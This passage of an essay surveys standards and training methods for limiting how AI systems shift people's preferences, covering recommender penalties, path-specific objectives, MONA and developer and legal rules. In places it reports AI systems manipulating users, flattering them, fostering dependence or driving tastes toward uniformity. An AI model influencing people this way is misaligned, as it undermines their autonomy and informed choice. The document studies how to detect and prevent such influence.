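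Yudkowsky is stricter about people helping one another. He thinks they shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wants beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at it and too inclined to meddle. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. He makes an exception for something as powerful as a genie, which shouldn't carry out a disastrous wish just because Fred insists. An assistant that orders dinner is surely closer to a friend than to a genie.

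### Judging how a want changed

All these standards except the ban on influence are based on outcomes. They differ in whose ratings they use, but none takes into account how someone came to have those ratings. When Diana's and Bob's ratings are the same, an AI needs other information to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, such as whether they would welcome the change and how it would come about.

Meta-preferences could supply some of it. Alice's first request was a preference about which of her later wants the assistant should obey. People can also have preferences about how their wants are changed, for example that nobody should change their politics except by giving them reasons, and an AI could ask about these. But relaxed Alice may also have new meta-preferences, and the assistant would then have to choose again between earlier and later ones.

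The assistant could reduce the problem by asking Alice at the start whether she wants it to refuse for good or only until she has slept on it, and whether a new diagnosis would be a reason to drop the rule. If she chooses a one-day delay, the assistant can respect both her resolution and a lasting change of mind, though she may well get annoyed while she waits.

Nora Ammann, a researcher who has written about AI and value change, looks at the process more directly. Ammann considers a change in someone's values legitimate to the extent that the person determines it themselves, and considers influence illegitimate when it weakens their ability to notice, resist or redirect it. If Alice relaxed after reading her own blood tests, the change would probably be legitimate, but it probably wouldn't be if the assistant had stopped mentioning the tests. A good process can still end badly, since Derek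 might become a poet fully understanding what it involves and be miserable.

*Constructive Alignment* combines the two kinds of test. It gives the AI the aim of improving a person's wellbeing and limits how the AI may do so with five constraints:

- Inner coherence: the conflict between a person's urges, goals, identity and values, added up over time, stays below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: the person's dissatisfaction, looking back from the end of the period, stays below a limit.
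- Bounded influence: the person's wants don't move too far or too fast from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that affect the person's wants don't increase on average.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

The first two constraints mostly concern where the person ends up, and the next two concern how they got there. Together they rule out more cases than any one of them would alone. For example, the converted Bob would endorse his conversion, but the AI would have exceeded its limit on influence and given him false beliefs.

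The limit on influence has an odd consequence, though. If Δ(t) is the distance at step t between the wants the AI is expected to produce and the wants expected under the baseline, the constraint is

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B is the total budget and δ the most the wants may differ at any one step. A permanent change uses up some of the budget at every step, however good it is. With B = 5, an AI that moved someone's taste in music by 0.1 would run out after 50 steps, even if the person loved the new music. Choosing a different baseline can help. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing a teaching system with a human tutor, who would also have changed what the student likes. The paper leaves B, δ and the way of measuring distance open, and says that systems with more influence need stricter guarantees.

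### When everyone's values are changing

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* uses another kind of outcome standard: how well people's values fit the conditions they live in. In its model, each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and pulls the user toward it. Because the picture comes from past behaviour, it is always slightly out of date. If the values that suit the environment shift at a steady speed *v*, a user who isn't influenced by other people ends up behind by

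lag = v(α + λ)/(λw)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture and *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience. With the paper's default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the lag is 40*v*, twice what it would be without any pull. If α rises to 0.5, the lag rises to 120*v*.

The user may not notice, because the gap between their values and the assistant's picture of them settles at *v*/λ, or 10*v* with these settings, however strong the pull is. So the assistant seems to know the user equally well no matter how far both have fallen behind. The paper calls this a trust trap and shows that flattery makes it harder to escape. If institutions also follow public opinion, society itself changes more slowly.

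The proposed remedy is for the assistant to pull less strongly on a user whose values have fallen behind, and to update its picture of the user faster. To do this, it must know where the user's values ought to be heading. The model treats the environment as setting the right direction, which the paper acknowledges could be wrong, for instance when a society is eroding human rights. If all of Alice's neighbours took up fast food, an assistant using this standard might help her do the same.

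### Building a standard into a system

Engineers who settle on a standard still need a way to train or test for it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how a recommender would change people's tastes before anyone uses it. They train a model on records of what an earlier recommender showed people and what those people chose. At each step, the model estimates a person's current tastes and uses them to predict the next choice. Engineers can then simulate the same people using a new recommender to predict how their tastes would drift.

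To judge the drift, they compare it with "safe" shifts, which they trust not to be especially harmful. One option is no change from the initial tastes. Another is the change that would happen if people saw items at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender. The measure is

D = sum of [value of each chosen item under the new tastes − its value under the safe tastes]

Suppose a feed has changed someone so that they rate each of ten videos 9, when they would have rated each 2 with the safe tastes. Then D = 10 × (9 − 2) = 70, and a recommender trained with a penalty on D loses much of what it gained by changing them. But D is negative if the change lowers their ratings overall, so a feed that left people bored with everything might look harmless by this measure, even though it had changed them a great deal.

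In simulations, the learned model predicted people's tastes almost as well as one given the true rules by which they changed. A recommender that planned ahead drove users toward a single taste. It scored 35% worse on safety than a short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. Users still engaged with the penalised recommender's items. But the users were simulated, and the method assumes that engineers know how tastes lead to choices. Random items are also a questionable stand-in for doing nothing, since a random feed can change people's tastes too.

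Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the AI's incentive to change people. They call something "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to harm it deliberately, and a person's political beliefs are one example. An AI's action can raise its reward along several causal paths. A recommendation may earn a click because the viewer already likes the video, or it may change the viewer so that they click on more videos later. Their training method counts only the reward that comes through the first path.

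It does this by scoring each action *a* as

U(a, Z_default)

which is the total reward if the AI takes action *a* while the person's wants, Z, develop as they would have after some default action. Take Bob, with doing nothing as the default. The AI scores ten steps of conspiracy videos by his original wants, at −1,000, and ten steps of doing nothing at 100. Converting him no longer raises its score. In the real world a video would still convert him, but the AI gets no credit for his new enthusiasm.

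Derek would fare worse. The default leaves his ambition in place, so the AI would keep scoring poetry by it and push him to write. Carroll and colleagues group both methods with the standard based on the wants people would have had without the AI, and both have its weaknesses.

Path-specific training also doesn't prevent an AI from damaging people's wants by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare the ideal case to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it. Their method is safe only if people's wants are similarly hard to damage without trying. Carroll and colleagues point out that this wasn't true of the users in Farquhar and colleagues' own simulation of a recommender. The separate paths are also difficult to measure. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't isolate them, so engineers need a causal model of how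 people's wants develop.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later made the link to intention more exact. It proves that, under the paper's definition, an AI can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from the AI's decision through that outcome to its utility. Cutting the path removes the intention, though the effect may remain. In 2025, Farquhar and others at Google DeepMind proposed a related method called MONA, which rewards an AI one step at a time and relies on an overseer to judge whether each step is likely to turn out well. The overseer could mark down a reply for making Alice dependent, but would have to recognise that effect from that one step.

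### The rules that developers and governments have set

Developers also publish rules for how their models should influence people. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to maximise engagement or reliance. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

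Reflective endorsement is close to Yudkowsky's idea, but it extrapolates only one person's wants, and only a short way. It works well for the code but doesn't settle Alice's case, because on reflection she might endorse her diet in January and her burger in June. The constitution adds a test of the process, treating it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about. The assistant that quietly soothed Alice's worries would probably fail this test even if she was delighted with the result.

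*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* notes that the constitution favours judgement over rigid rules, and suggests that judgement could cope better with changing circumstances. However, judgement is harder for outsiders to check. For example, they can count how often a model tells lonely users to ring a friend more easily than they can determine whether it correctly judged what each user would endorse.

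The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by manipulating them or concealing relevant facts. It also tells the assistant to support people's ties to others and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. This protects the other influences in a person's life without requiring the assistant to decide which of their wants is the true one. It would suit Ravi, because his sister might notice a change in him that he had missed.

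The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of influence since February 2025. Article 5 covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only when the technique leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

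The article combines a test of the process, a comparison with what would have happened otherwise and a test of the outcome. It applies whether the distortion is the objective or only the effect, so removing an AI's incentive to cause it wouldn't by itself protect a company. But the ban covers harmful decisions, not changes in wants. Vaniver's AI could keep handing out personal cookies, since nobody suffers significant harm. A feed that slowly changed someone's tastes by showing them ordinary videos would probably be legal too.

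Laws on companion chatbots are more specific. Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires such a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires services to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. Both states require services to have a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

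Most of these rules correct a false belief or interrupt a long session. They don't limit how much a chatbot may increase someone's wish for its company. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warmer manner made people want AI company more, even though they knew they were talking to an AI. An earlier draft of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards, which slot machines also use to keep people playing, but lawmakers removed that part.

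Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 come closer to the problem. They would forbid providers of humanlike chatbots from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human contact a design goal. An inspector could look for such a goal in a company's plans. But the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to manipulate people without anyone planning it, so an inspector would also have to test what a chatbot does to its users.
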